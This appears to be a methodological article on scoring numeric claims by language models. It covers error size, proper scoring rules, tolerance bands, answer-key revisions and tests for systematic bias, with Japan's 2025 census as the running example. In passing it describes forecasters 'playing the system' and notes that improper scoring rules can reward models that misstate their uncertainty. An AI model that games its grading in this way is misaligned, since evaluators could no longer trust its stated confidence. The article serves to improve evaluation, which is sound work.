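# Scoring the numbers language models state by how far off they are

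## Numeric claims, errors and scoring rules

Much of what language models write contains numbers, including populations, prices, drug doses and guesses at quantities that nobody has measured. A numeric claim states a quantity that someone can compare with a true value. Most benchmarks grade each such claim as right or wrong. People who forecast weather, economies and epidemics instead measure how far off each number was and check whether the uncertainty stated with it was about the right size. The formulas they use, called scoring rules, work as well on a language model's answers as on a meteorologist's.

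Suppose four models are asked how many people lived in Japan on 1 October 2025. The final census count was 122,972,528, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026). One model gives the exact count, one is 2% too high, and one is too high by a factor of ten. The fourth gives a stated range, meaning a lower and an upper bound with a confidence level. The table shows how each answer is graded by exact matching and by a 5% tolerance band, which counts any answer within 5% of the true value as right.

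| Answer | Answer minus true value | Exact matching | 5% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122,972,528 | 0 | right | right |
| 125.4 million | +2.4 million | wrong | right |
| 1.23 billion | +1.1 billion | wrong | wrong |
| 120 to 126 million, 90% confidence | depends on the point chosen | no rule | no rule |

Exact matching marks both 125.4 million and 1.23 billion wrong for Japan's population, although the second is about ten times too high. The 5% band separates them but gives 125.4 million the same mark as the exact count. Narrowing the band to 1% marks both wrong again. Neither exact matching nor a tolerance band can score a range. A grader can throw the range out, or can take the midpoint and discard the width and the confidence level, which were the reason for giving a range.

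A model could easily make an error of this size by repeating the 2020 census count. Xinhua's *Japan's population falls 2.5 pct from 2020 to 2025* (2026) reported that the 2025 count was about 3.17 million lower, so the model's answer would be 2.6% too high.

The answer key, the value that an evaluation treats as true, can itself be inexact. In May 2026 the Japanese government published a preliminary census count of Japan's population, 123,049,524, which appears in Jiji Press' *Japan's Population Drops by Record 3.09 M* (2026). The final count four months later was 76,996 lower, so exact matching against it would mark the preliminary count wrong. Xinhua's *Population of Japanese nationals falls below 120 mln for 1st time* (2026) gives a different official total, 123,767,642 for 1 January 2026, about 0.6% above the census figure. A question that asks for "the population of Japan" with no date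 or source has several defensible keys, and an evaluator can learn very little from an error smaller than the gap between them.

### The size and direction of an error

A point answer is a single number with no stated uncertainty. Its signed error is the answer minus the true value. The two wrong point answers above have signed errors of +2.4 million and +1.1 billion. The second error is about 456 times the first, but right-or-wrong grading scores both answers the same.

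The sign of an error becomes useful when there are many answers. Of Japan's 47 prefectures, only Tokyo grew between 2020 and 2025, by about 189,000 people. A model that answered 47 prefecture questions with the 2020 counts would be too low for Tokyo and too high everywhere else. Its errors would average about 75,600 people with the signs ignored and still about +67,500 with the signs kept, because so few of them cancel. Its answers would add up to a national total 3.17 million too high. Error that keeps the same direction across many answers is called systematic error, or bias. A second model could make errors just as large but with the directions evenly mixed, so that its signed errors averaged close to zero and its national total was nearly right.

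### Points, ranges and distributions

The US National Weather Service began a nationwide program of rain probabilities in 1965, but a decade later its public temperature forecasts were still single numbers or, occasionally, ranges. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) pointed out that readers can't tell how confident a forecaster is from a range alone. A high "between 70 and 76 degrees" might be nearly certain in settled weather but have only a 50% chance in changeable weather. If the forecaster attaches a probability to the range, the forecast can be checked.

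A range with a confidence level is still a partial answer. A forecaster who gives a 50% range for tomorrow's high could also have given a 75% or 90% range, and each describes only some of what the forecaster expects. The complete answer is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible interval of values. Murphy and Winkler thought full distributions were too slow to produce and too awkward to publish, and they settled on ranges as a workable summary. A language model can likewise give a point, a range with a confidence level, or a distribution.

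Three terms describe how good a set of ranges is. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. Ranges are well calibrated when their coverage matches the stated confidence, so 90% ranges should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are. A single answer can't show calibration. The fourth model's range for Japan contained the true value, as a 90% range usually should, but a range from zero to ten billion would also have contained it.

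Murphy and Winkler tested calibration on four experienced weather forecasters in Denver. Two of them gave 50% and 75% ranges and chose the widths themselves. These ranges contained the outcome at rates very close to the stated probabilities, and they were much narrower than ranges derived from past climate records. The other two forecasters were given ranges of fixed width and chose the probabilities, which were on average considerably higher than how often the outcome fell within the range. With only two people in each group, the difference could be due to the format or to the individuals. The results do show that skilled people can state calibrated ranges, at least for a quantity they forecast daily and then observe.

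The statisticians Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, described the aim of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. Their simulation shows that an evaluator who checks coverage and then picks the narrowest ranges can miss the set with the best interval score, a measure that adds to each range's width a penalty for how far outside it the truth falls. They generated 100,000 forecasts of a random process and compared three ways of building 95% ranges. All three had coverage within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. Their average widths were 3.79, 4.00 and 5.45, and their average interval scores were 10.64, 9.55 and 16.09. Lower scores are better, so the middle set did best. The method behind the narrowest set kept its average width down partly by shrinking the range to a single point just when the process was least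 predictable. Coverage and average width did not show this because each was computed over the whole set.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated range or distribution and the true value. It is easy to write one that rewards forecasters for reporting something other than what they think. If a rule counts only whether ranges contain the truth, forecasters do best by making every range enormous, and if it rewards only narrowness, they do best by giving ranges of zero width.

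Meteorologists had complained for decades that forecasters could game the schemes used to grade them when Brier (1950) proposed a remedy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who studied the grading scheme because it was easier than studying the weather, which he called "playing the system." For each possible outcome, his score squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as one if the outcome occurred and zero if it did not. The squares are then added, so a perfect score is zero and the worst is two.

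Brier illustrated his scoring rule, in which lower scores are better, with ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times. The actual forecasts varied between occasions and scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best by stating a 30% chance of rain every time, which would score 0.42. Stating 20% every time would score 0.44. By the same arithmetic, stating with certainty that it would not rain on any of the ten occasions scores 0.60, worse than either constant forecast, even though a right-or-wrong grader would give that forecaster seven out of ten.

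A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's real belief gives the best possible expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. This guarantee holds on average, so a lucky overconfident answer can still beat a careful one on any single question.

Whether a scoring rule is proper matters even if the language model being scored has never encountered the rule, because it affects how models are ranked. Under an improper rule, a model that misstates its uncertainty can rank above one that states it accurately, and a developer who trains models against that rule will get models that misstate their uncertainty more. The choice among proper rules matters too, because they can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

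### From rain to ranges and distributions

Brier's score applied to events that fall into categories, such as rain or no rain. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the general principle to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy.

Extending the idea to quantities took longer. Winkler published the interval score for stated ranges in 1972, though Gneiting and Raftery also credit 1968 work by Dunsmore as a source. Large forecasting competitions have used versions of the score, as has the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected epidemic forecasts during the pandemic. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) supports this practice with a proof. For ranges that leave equal probability on either side, the interval score is essentially the only suitable score that treats misses above and below alike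 and doesn't change when every value shifts by the same amount.

Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, then developed families of scores for full distributions. They had objected in a 1973 research report that existing scores for distributions used only the probability density at the true value and ignored how much probability lay close by, so a forecast that narrowly missed could score as badly as one that missed by a wide margin. Their solution was to cut the number line at some point, treat "the truth lies below this point" as a yes-or-no event, score the forecast on that event, and repeat for every possible cut. A forecast with most of its probability near the truth does badly on only a few of the cuts. One of these scores is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), now the most popular score for numeric forecasts in meteorology.

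By the time Gneiting and Raftery wrote their 2007 synthesis, the field had separate scores for probabilities, quantiles, ranges and distributions. They gave a general condition for a scoring rule to be proper and showed how the separate scores fit together. They treated scores as rewards, but most later work reverses the sign, so that a lower score is better.

### An early proposal for language models

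The suggestion to judge language models' numbers by their size predates today's chatbots. In 2018, a language model was typically a small neural network that predicted the next word of a text and treated "1.75" as another word in its vocabulary. It replaced any number outside the vocabulary with a generic "unknown" symbol. The usual measure of quality, perplexity, depended on the probability the model gave to the exact word that followed, so it gave no credit for numbers close to the correct one.

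Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, proposed measuring the distance between the number to which a model assigned the highest probability and the number in the text. They tried this on clinical records from the London Chest Hospital and on paragraphs from scientific papers. One of their models placed a smooth distribution over the number line instead of choosing from a list or composing digits. On the scientific text, this model was worse at predicting the exact digits than a model that wrote numbers digit by digit, with a perplexity on numbers of 683 against 520, but its typical error was smaller, with a median of 2.1 against 3.0.

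These early results also show that the choice of error measure can change how models compare with a simple baseline. On the clinical records, always guessing the median number gave an average error of 426% of the true value, which was better than every model except the one with the smooth distribution. But on median percentage error, the same guess did worse than all the models. The two measures disagreed because a few very large errors dominated the average.

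These results are dated, and the models were tiny by current standards. The models filled in numbers in running text, which is quite different from answering a question. The number-line test also scored only the most probable value, not the stated uncertainty.

### Settled facts and future quantities

Those models guessed at numbers that were already in the hospital records, whereas a temperature forecaster predicts a high that nobody can look up yet. Scoring rules apply to both cases because they require only a stated answer and, eventually, a true value. But the scores mean different things, so an evaluator has to keep them separate.

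A question can ask for a number that is already public but that a given model may not have learned, such as Japan's population on 1 October 2025, or for one that nobody knows yet, such as the count from the 2030 census. The same question can change from a forecast to a matter of public record. In the summer of 2025, any figure for Japan's October population was a forecast. For months after census day, the number was fixed but no count had been published. The preliminary figures were released on 29 May 2026, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026* (2026), and from then on the answer could be looked up. A model whose training data ended before that date, and which cannot search the web, still has to estimate. An evaluator therefore needs to record when the value became public, when the model's training data ended, and whether the model could look things up.

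For a settled fact, the error measures a gap in what the model has learned or can find, and a good reference source can reduce it almost to zero. Some error is unavoidable when the quantity lies in the future, so even the best forecaster needs to give a range. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of questions confuses the forecaster's skill with how predictable the quantities are. A model could score worse just because it was asked more questions about 2030.

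Scoring settled facts and forecasts together can also make poor calibration look good. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of each, and its 90% ranges contain the true value for 99% of the facts and 81% of the forecasts. Its overall coverage is 90%, but its ranges are too wide for the facts and too narrow for the forecasts.

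## How benchmarks grade numbers today, and which numbers to grade by error

Benchmarks that ask language models for numbers mostly use settled facts and calculations. Some count an answer as right only if it is exact, and one accepts answers that are up to 15% off.

### The rules in use

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data company Databricks, has 133 questions about figures in US Treasury bulletins. Almost all the answers are numbers. It uses exact matching for its main score but also reports accuracy at tolerances of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

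When models answer from memory, their scores depend heavily on the choice of band. Without documents or web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each matched the key on 3 of the 133 questions, and GPT-5.4 matched it on one. With a 5% band, the three models scored between 17% and 24%, so they roughly knew many figures that exact matching marked wrong. On a question about a federal debt ratio, models used another agency's figures and the wrong definition of debt but ended up about 0.5% from the key, which is wrong under a 0.1% band and right under a 1% band.

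*LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data analyses, also requires exact numbers unless the key for a question states a tolerance. Under its grading instructions, trailing zeros don't matter, but an answer of 0.12 is wrong when the key is 0.125, an error of 4%.

People can rarely read an exact value off a chart, so benchmarks for chart questions commonly accept answers within 5% of the correct value. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps that band for most numbers but requires an exact match for years. If the correct answer were 2008, a 5% band would accept any year from 1908 to 2108. *ChartAgent* (2025), which introduces a system for answering chart questions, tests whether the choice of 5% matters by comparing the ten best models on the ChartBench benchmark at several tolerances. Accuracy rose as the band widened to 10% and 15%, but the ChartAgent system ranked first at every tolerance tested.

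*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026), a nuclear engineering benchmark, has the widest tolerance band. It accepts answers within 15% of the reference answer on 206 numeric questions based on textbook exercises, because correct solutions can differ in rounding or in the constants used. Accuracy ranged from 3% for Mistral 7B Instruct to 79% for gpt-oss-120B.

One of their questions asks how much natural uranium it takes to make fuel containing 1 kg of uranium-235. The answer key gives 200 kg, but the correct amount depends on how enriched the fuel is and how much uranium-235 stays in the waste, and the question gives neither. For fuel enriched to 3%, the standard calculation gives about 183 kg if the waste contains 0.2% uranium-235 and about 219 kg if it contains 0.3%. The 15% tolerance reasonably accepts both, but it also accepts 172 kg from a model that made an arithmetic mistake.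 Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of tolerance may affect the results, especially on questions that need high precision.

Other benchmarks set the tolerance question by question. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, came with an instruction that a number had to be correct to the last significant figure in the key, so the tolerance depends on how precisely the key is written. If the key for Japan's population is "123 million", any number that rounds to 123 million is right, but if the key is 122,972,528, only that number is. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) drops the instruction and writes an accepted range into each key. Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature, which make up 89 questions or 44% of the numeric ones, still need an exact match. The others get a margin that depends on the quantity.

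*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 146 biology problems with a grading program. The problems involve analyzing data on where genes are active in a tissue. Because analysts can reasonably choose different methods, the researchers looked for questions whose answers stay the same under any reasonable method. This makes grading easier but rules out many questions a biologist might want to ask.

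### Averaging several tolerances

Some researchers give partial credit instead. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves AI agents by revising their instructions and tools. Its scorer tests each number at tolerances of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10% and averages the five results, so an exact answer gets 1.0, an answer within 0.1% gets 0.8, and an answer more than 10% off gets zero. The table applies this scorer and the simpler rules to four answers about Japan's population in October 2025. The first answer is the preliminary census count.

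| Rule | 123.05 million (0.06% too high) | 125.4 million (2% too high) | 137.7 million (12% too high) | 1.23 billion (ten times too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1% band | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5% band | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 15% band | right | right | right | wrong |
| Average of five tolerances | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged score is a coarse measure of the size of the error. Suppose a grader tested an answer at every tolerance from 0 to 10% instead of at only five. An answer that is 2% off would fail at every tolerance below 2% and pass at the rest, so it would fail a fifth of the tests. An answer 4% off would fail two fifths. The share of failed tests grows in proportion to the error until the error reaches 10%, where the answer fails every test. Averaging right-or-wrong grades over enough tolerances therefore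 gives an error score with a cap.

With only five tolerances, the score moves in jumps. A model that improves from 4.9% off to 1.1% off gains nothing, but one that improves from 1.1% to 0.9% gains 0.2. Three of the five tolerances are at 1% or below, so the score is most sensitive to small errors. An answer that is 12% too high gets the same score as one that is ten times too high, and the score doesn't show whether answers are too high or too low.

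Very different models can also get the same average. A model that is exact on 40% of questions and outside every tolerance on the rest scores 0.4, and so does one that is always 3% off. Separate accuracies would distinguish them, because the first model has 40% accuracy at every tolerance, while the second has zero at tolerances up to 1% and 100% from 5% upwards. An evaluator who uses a tiered scorer should publish all five accuracies and, better still, keep the signed errors, so that anyone can compute the other scores later.

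Tiered scores are also hard to compare between papers. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026) uses five tolerances for OfficeQA answers too, but they are 0, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. An answer 0.5% off passes four of these but only three of SkillSmith's.

### The case for strict grading

A serious mistake can produce a tiny numerical error. Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *TreasuryQA Bench*, gave ten AI agents 70 questions about scanned Treasury records, with three attempts at each. One question asks for the percentage change in a Census Bureau account's net outlays between fiscal years 1979 and 1980. The printed subtotal for 1979 is $50,521,194.74, but the account's rows add up to $50,531,194.75. The increase is 9.11% with the correct subtotal and 9.13% with the misprint.

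In eight of the 30 attempts, the agent answered 9.13. That is 0.2% away from the answer key, so it would pass with a 1% tolerance and get 0.6 from SkillSmith's scorer. But those agents had relied on a figure that the rest of the table contradicts. The benchmark has seven tasks with a misprint like this, and agents succeeded in 24% of attempts on them, compared with 41% on the other tasks. In 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway.

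Another question asks for the states' combined balance in the unemployment trust fund in June 1945, which was $6,679,298,407.45. In 16 of 30 attempts, the agent misread a faint 8 as a 6 and gave a total $2,000 too low, an error of 0.00003%. Tambi and colleagues point out that a 1% tolerance would have accepted every wrong number agents gave for this question. Their grading program allows for rounding errors of about a dollar on dollar amounts and accepts errors of a small fraction of a percent on other answers. They also tried a language model as the grader, with the same answer keys, and it passed 32 wrong answers, most of them off by one digit.

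A small mistake can also produce a large error. A third question asks how much certain State Department appropriations changed from fiscal 1923 to fiscal 1924. They fell by $26,840.92. In seven attempts, the agent got a 1923 total that was $90,000 too low, or about 1%, and answered that appropriations had risen by $63,159.08. The error is more than three times the size of the correct answer because the two totals are nearly equal, so the difference between them is small. In exact calculations like these, the size of the error depends heavily on the arithmetic in the question and is a poor guide to how badly the agent went wrong.

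Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, found a similar problem with numbers that agents copied correctly from the wrong place. They asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings. For each number in the replies, they checked whether it matched the cited source and, separately, whether it referred to the right company, item, period and unit. They call a number that passes the first check but fails the second "right number, wrong account." The resulting errors vary enormously in size.

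| What the agent did | Answer | Key | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave one firm's shares as the Point72 group's holding | 256 | 2,854,645 | about 11,000 times too low |
| Gave one firm's shares as Prudential's group holding | 23,240,649 | 28,526,203 | 19% too low |
| Gave Microsoft's first-quarter figure for year-end | 7,832 | 9,227 | 15% too low |
| Gave part of Exxon Mobil's current debt as the whole | 4,892 | 4,955 | 1.3% too low |

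Mistakes of this kind accounted for 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. The category is broad because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The share falls to between 54% and 72% if we exclude cases where the mistake was visible only in the final result. On the hardest questions, which asked for the combined holdings of a group of firms, about 91% of the numbers matched their source, but fewer than half referred to the right thing.

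Comparing answers with a key catches most of these mistakes, but of 374 such claims that had a numeric key, 37 matched it anyway, mostly because the agent gave the right amount for the wrong period. Exact matching marks these 37 correct and an error score gives them an error of zero, so only checking the source can find them.

### Which numbers to grade by error

If two careful people with the same materials would arrive at the same number, the evaluator should require an exact match, allowing only for rounding. Any gap is then evidence of a mistake, and its size is little help in finding the cause. If careful people would give different numbers, or if the model has to estimate, an exact match is partly luck and the size of the error is much more informative.

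| Kind of number | Example | Main grade |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, year or small count | the year 2008 | exact match |
| Figure in a document the model has | the 1945 trust-fund balance | exact match, after rounding |
| Calculation with every input fixed | the 9.11% increase in outlays | exact match, after rounding |
| Calculation that leaves assumptions open | the natural uranium needed for fuel | size of the error |
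| Value estimated from a chart | the height of an unlabeled bar | size of the error |
| Statistic or measurement recalled from memory | Japan's population in 2025 | size of the error |
| Quantity that nobody knows yet | the 2030 census count | size of the error and stated uncertainty |

The same question can belong in different rows for different models. An OfficeQA Pro question is a lookup for an agent that has the Treasury bulletins, so exact matching suits it. For a model working from memory, it is closer to an estimate. Exact matching put all three models below 3% when they worked from memory, too low to distinguish a model that can roughly estimate the federal debt from one that can't.

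For lookups and exact calculations, evaluators can also report both grades, but they should keep them separate because they measure different things. The share of exact matches shows how reliably the agent works, and the errors show how much its mistakes would matter to a user. Someone who uses the 1945 trust-fund figure will hardly notice that it is $2,000 too low, but someone told that appropriations rose when they fell could draw the wrong conclusion.

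Error scores need more careful handling of units than right-or-wrong grading does. When Databricks gave some OfficeQA questions to people, one kind of mistake was answering 19.519 trillion when the question asked for millions and the correct answer was 19,519,306. A program that ignores the units would find that answer off by a factor of a million. Right-or-wrong grading would only mark one question wrong, but an error that large can dominate an average. Percentage errors also fail when the correct answer is zero, because the formula divides by it. The spreadsheet grader in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* normally allows a 1% error, but it switches to a fixed tolerance of 0.01 if either value is zero.

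### Answers without a number

TreasuryQA Bench counts a refusal as a failure, the same as a wrong figure. A refusal has no error to measure, so an evaluator who scores by error has to decide how to treat it. Refusals can be common. Models refused 10% to 15% of the OfficeQA Pro questions when they had no documents. In *NumTrace*, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each refused 17% to 18% of the items the questions asked for, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash refused 3%.

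If evaluators leave refusals out of the average, a model can lower its average error by answering only the questions it finds easy. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions answered next to every average error. Comparing two models on the questions both answered also helps, although these may be easier than the full set.

Zhu and colleagues included items that a company's filing does not report, for which the correct reply is to decline to give a number and say that the item is not reported. Items like these have no true value to measure an error from, so they should be scored as right or wrong.

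### Fixing the answer key

A 15% band can absorb a key that is 1% off, but an error score can't, so it needs more accurate keys.

Official revisions often cause trouble. The Treasury bulletins often print a preliminary figure and replace it in a later issue. For example, the September 2013 issue gives liabilities to foreigners for three months of that year, and the December issue revises all three figures. *OfficeQA Pro* tells agents to use the latest revision unless the question says otherwise, but agents often stop at the first plausible figure. Zhu and colleagues dealt with changing filings by freezing a collection of 2,163 documents and building every answer key from it.

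Freezing the documents works well when the model has to answer from them. A model that answers from memory may have learned an earlier figure, so the evaluator should also save older published values and their dates. If a wrong answer matches an older value, the model probably has outdated information. For instance, an answer of 123,049,524 for Japan's population in October 2025 would almost certainly come from the preliminary count.

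Even when nothing is revised, the correct answer can depend on how a value is defined. Zhu and colleagues listed 216 rules that affect their answer keys. The rules are clear, since a programmer who saw only the written rules reproduced 443 of 444 sampled answers. But only 22 of them follow an outside authority such as the US securities regulator. The other 194 are the researchers' own choices, and other reasonable choices would change some of the values.

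The researchers also compared two versions of the keys, one that accepts listed alternatives and one that accepts only the main value. The share of claims that referred to the right thing changed by at most half a percentage point. Any evaluator with debatable keys can run this check with little effort by regrading the saved answers.

If a question leaves out the year, the unit or the source, it is best to rewrite it. Tambi and colleagues reworded eight questions that people could read in two ways. When rewriting isn't possible, the evaluator can list every defensible correct answer and measure the error from the one nearest the model's. Suppose a question asks for Japan's population without a date, and the model answers 125.4 million. That is 2.4 million above the census count but 1.6 million above the official total for January 2026, so 1.6 million is the fairer error.

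A benchmark should accept alternative answers only when the question is really ambiguous. Tambi and colleagues accept a second range only if the question has a second reasonable reading, and they never accept a figure that contradicts the totals in its own table.

Some questions have a range of right answers. Biologists who analyze spatial gene data discard cells in which they detect too few genes. Workman and colleagues put a reasonable minimum at 5 to 20 genes for some spatial methods. The median choice was 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 200 for five of the other six models. Measuring error from the nearest edge of the range treats 10 and 15 as equally correct and counts 200 as ten times too high.

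### Keys that contain measurement error

Nobody knows the exact value of some well-defined quantities, such as the number of people in a country or the mass of a distant planet. The error an evaluator computes for these is the model's error minus the error in the answer key. If the key is 2% too high, a perfect answer will look about 2% too low.

Over many questions, errors in the answer keys distort some measures more than others. If the keys are too high as often as they are too low, their errors largely cancel in the average signed error, so the evaluator can still detect a model's bias. They do not cancel in the average size of the errors, where even a perfect model would score above zero. If the keys mostly err in one direction, their errors look exactly like bias in the model. An evaluator who finds that a model is consistently 1% too low against one source should try a second source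 before concluding that the model is biased.

Uncertain answer keys can also make good ranges look overconfident. Suppose a model's 90% ranges are well calibrated, and the errors in the keys are independent of the model's errors and have the same spread. If both follow a bell curve, the ranges will contain the key only about 76% of the time. The model would appear to need wider ranges, even though the shortfall comes entirely from the keys.

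When a source publishes a margin of error, the evaluator can test the ranking by drawing a new key for each question from within its margin, rescoring all the models, and repeating this several hundred times. If two models keep changing places, the keys are not accurate enough to separate them.

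## Whether right-or-wrong grading hides small systematic errors

When grading accepts any answer within a tolerance band, a model can answer slightly too high on nearly every question and still get a nearly perfect score. Experiments with medical physics calculations show that tolerance bands accept such errors. Models also make systematic errors when they recall facts. Existing benchmarks may plausibly have hidden those errors, but this has not been shown.

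Suppose two models each estimate the prices of 100 machine parts that cost $1,000 apiece. Model A's estimates are 3% too high on average, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1%. Model B's are right on average, with a spread of about 2.2%. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, the models compare as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | +3% | 0 |
| Share of answers within 5% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
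| Share of answers within 1% | 2% | 35% |
| Average size of the errors, ignoring signs | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Typical error in the total for 100 parts | $3,000 | $220 |

Both models get the same score under the 5% band. But a buyer who adds up the 100 estimates will be about 3% off with model A and about 0.2% off with model B, because model B's errors mostly cancel.

Marking answers right if they fall within 1% of the true value separates the two models but doesn't show why they differ. A model that was always about 3% too low would pass 2% of the time, but so would an unbiased model whose errors had a spread of 35%. Averaging the sizes of the errors doesn't reveal the cause either, because average errors of 3.0% and 1.8% look like a modest difference in accuracy.

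### Testing for a systematic error

An evaluator can detect small systematic errors by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. The log error, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the true value, records both. An answer 3% too high has a log error of +0.030. An answer that is double the true value and one that is half of it count as equally wrong, with log errors of +0.69 and −0.69.

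The evaluator then averages the log errors and checks whether the average could be zero apart from chance. If *m* is the average, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of answers, the test statistic is

*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*)

The part in brackets is the standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of questions to another. If *t* is above 2 or below −2, chance is unlikely to explain the average. Model A's *t* would be about 30 after 100 answers, and model B's would usually be between −2 and 2. It's best to publish the average with its margin of error too, because with enough answers even a trivial bias will put *t* outside that range.

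Detecting a bias takes more questions when the errors are more spread out. If a model's answers are 3% too high on average, with a spread of 20%, an evaluator needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Pass rates would be little help here, because with a 5% band the model would pass 19.5% of questions, compared with 19.7% if it had no bias.

The test has to include the answers graded wrong. In the last example, the answers inside the 5% band would be only about 0.06% too high on average, because the band cuts off high and low errors at the same distance.

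Logarithms also limit the effect of very large errors. An answer ten times too high is off by +900% and an answer ten times too low is off by −90%, so the two average +405%, but their log errors cancel exactly. A single tenfold error among 100 answers still moves the average log error by 0.023, almost as much as model A's bias, so the median is worth reporting too. Log errors don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as economic growth. For those, the evaluator can average the plain signed errors.

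An overall average can hide biases in opposite directions. If a model's answers are 3% too high on half the questions and 3% too low on the other half, its average error is zero. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test by topic, period and region. WorldBench, a benchmark of country statistics, found that errors differ by region. With 20 groups, one will typically fail by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the threshold should be stricter. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of groups.

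Grouping answers by the true value can be misleading. A model that knows little about a country will sensibly guess a mid-sized population, which is too high for small countries and too low for large ones. This pattern would appear even if the model had no overall bias.

Related questions also provide less evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, the 46 prefecture answers are too high because they repeat the 2020 census. This is strong evidence that the model's data about Japan is outdated, but weak evidence that it overestimates populations in general.

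### An earlier argument about all-or-nothing grades

Earlier debate about what all-or-nothing grades hide was about progress. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described abilities that only larger models had and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden jumps in ability might come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability a model gives to the correct text improves smoothly.

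If a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, independently of the others, then raising that chance from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of exact matches from 3% to 33% to 77%. An evaluator who looked only at exact matches would miss most of the early progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that if unpredictability is what makes an ability "emergent", and a continuous metric makes the progress predictable, then the emergence is a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that they did not tell researchers to stop using all-or-nothing metrics.

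Later work found that the choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the models' training loss, their error at predicting text, fell below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

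The debate over whether models improve smoothly or suddenly is a good reason to record how far off their answers are. It isn't evidence about bias, because a model's answers can be consistently too high in either case.

### Mistakes that fit inside a band

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 12 models on calculations that medical physicists do, such as how much radiation a machine should deliver. Programs generate the questions, supply all the inputs and compute the answer key. The models scored between 33.3% and 100%, and four scored at least 99.3%.

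Nusrat based the tolerance bands on how much ordinary rounding could change an answer. For each type of question and level of difficulty, a program took 300 questions and changed every decimal input by a random amount of up to 0.05%. It did this 20 times per question and recorded the largest change in the answer. Nusrat took a value that covered 99% of the questions and added an allowance for rounding the final answer. Of the bands 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, Nusrat then chose the narrowest that was wide enough to cover the total.

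For calculations of machine output, the inputs contributed 0.31% and the final rounding 0.5%, so the band is 1%. Most other calculations also have a 1% band, but beam calibration has 0.5% and radioactive decay 2%. Nusrat widened the band from 1% to 2% for doses from radiation sources placed inside the body, because people who solve these problems also round the distances they calculate along the way.

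Nusrat then tested which mistakes these bands could catch, using a list of 97 mistakes written before any model took the test. Some mistakes can occur at several difficulty levels, which gave 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, a program made the mistake on 500 sets of inputs and counted how many wrong answers fell outside the band.

In 146 combinations, the mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the width allowed on either side. The bands rejected at least 95% of the wrong answers in 134 of these combinations and at least 71% in the other 12. In another 26 combinations, the typical change was smaller than the band, and the bands rejected at most 48% of the wrong answers. The table gives examples from the hardest level.

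| Mistake | Calculation | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the correction for the detector's voltage polarity | beam calibration | 0% |
| Reading two scatter factors at each other's field sizes | machine output | 1% |
| Using a formula for continuous beams on a pulsed beam | beam calibration | 44% |
| Leaving out the correction for charge lost in the detector | beam calibration | 70% |
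| Leaving out the inverse-square correction | machine output | 100% |

This experiment measures which mistakes a grader can detect from the final number. It involved no language models, so it doesn't measure how often they make those mistakes. It shows that a model could skip a required step every time and never lose a mark for it.

### One mistake in 19 of 20 answers

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the last mistake in the table on 19 of 20 questions. In these questions, the machine's stated output applies at a point slightly more than 100 cm from the radiation source, but the tumor is exactly 100 cm away, where the beam is stronger. The correction is ((100 + *d*)/100)², where *d* is the depth in centimeters at which the dose peaks. Without this correction, the answer is 3.0% to 6.5% too high, depending on the beam's energy, and a patient would get that much more radiation than prescribed.

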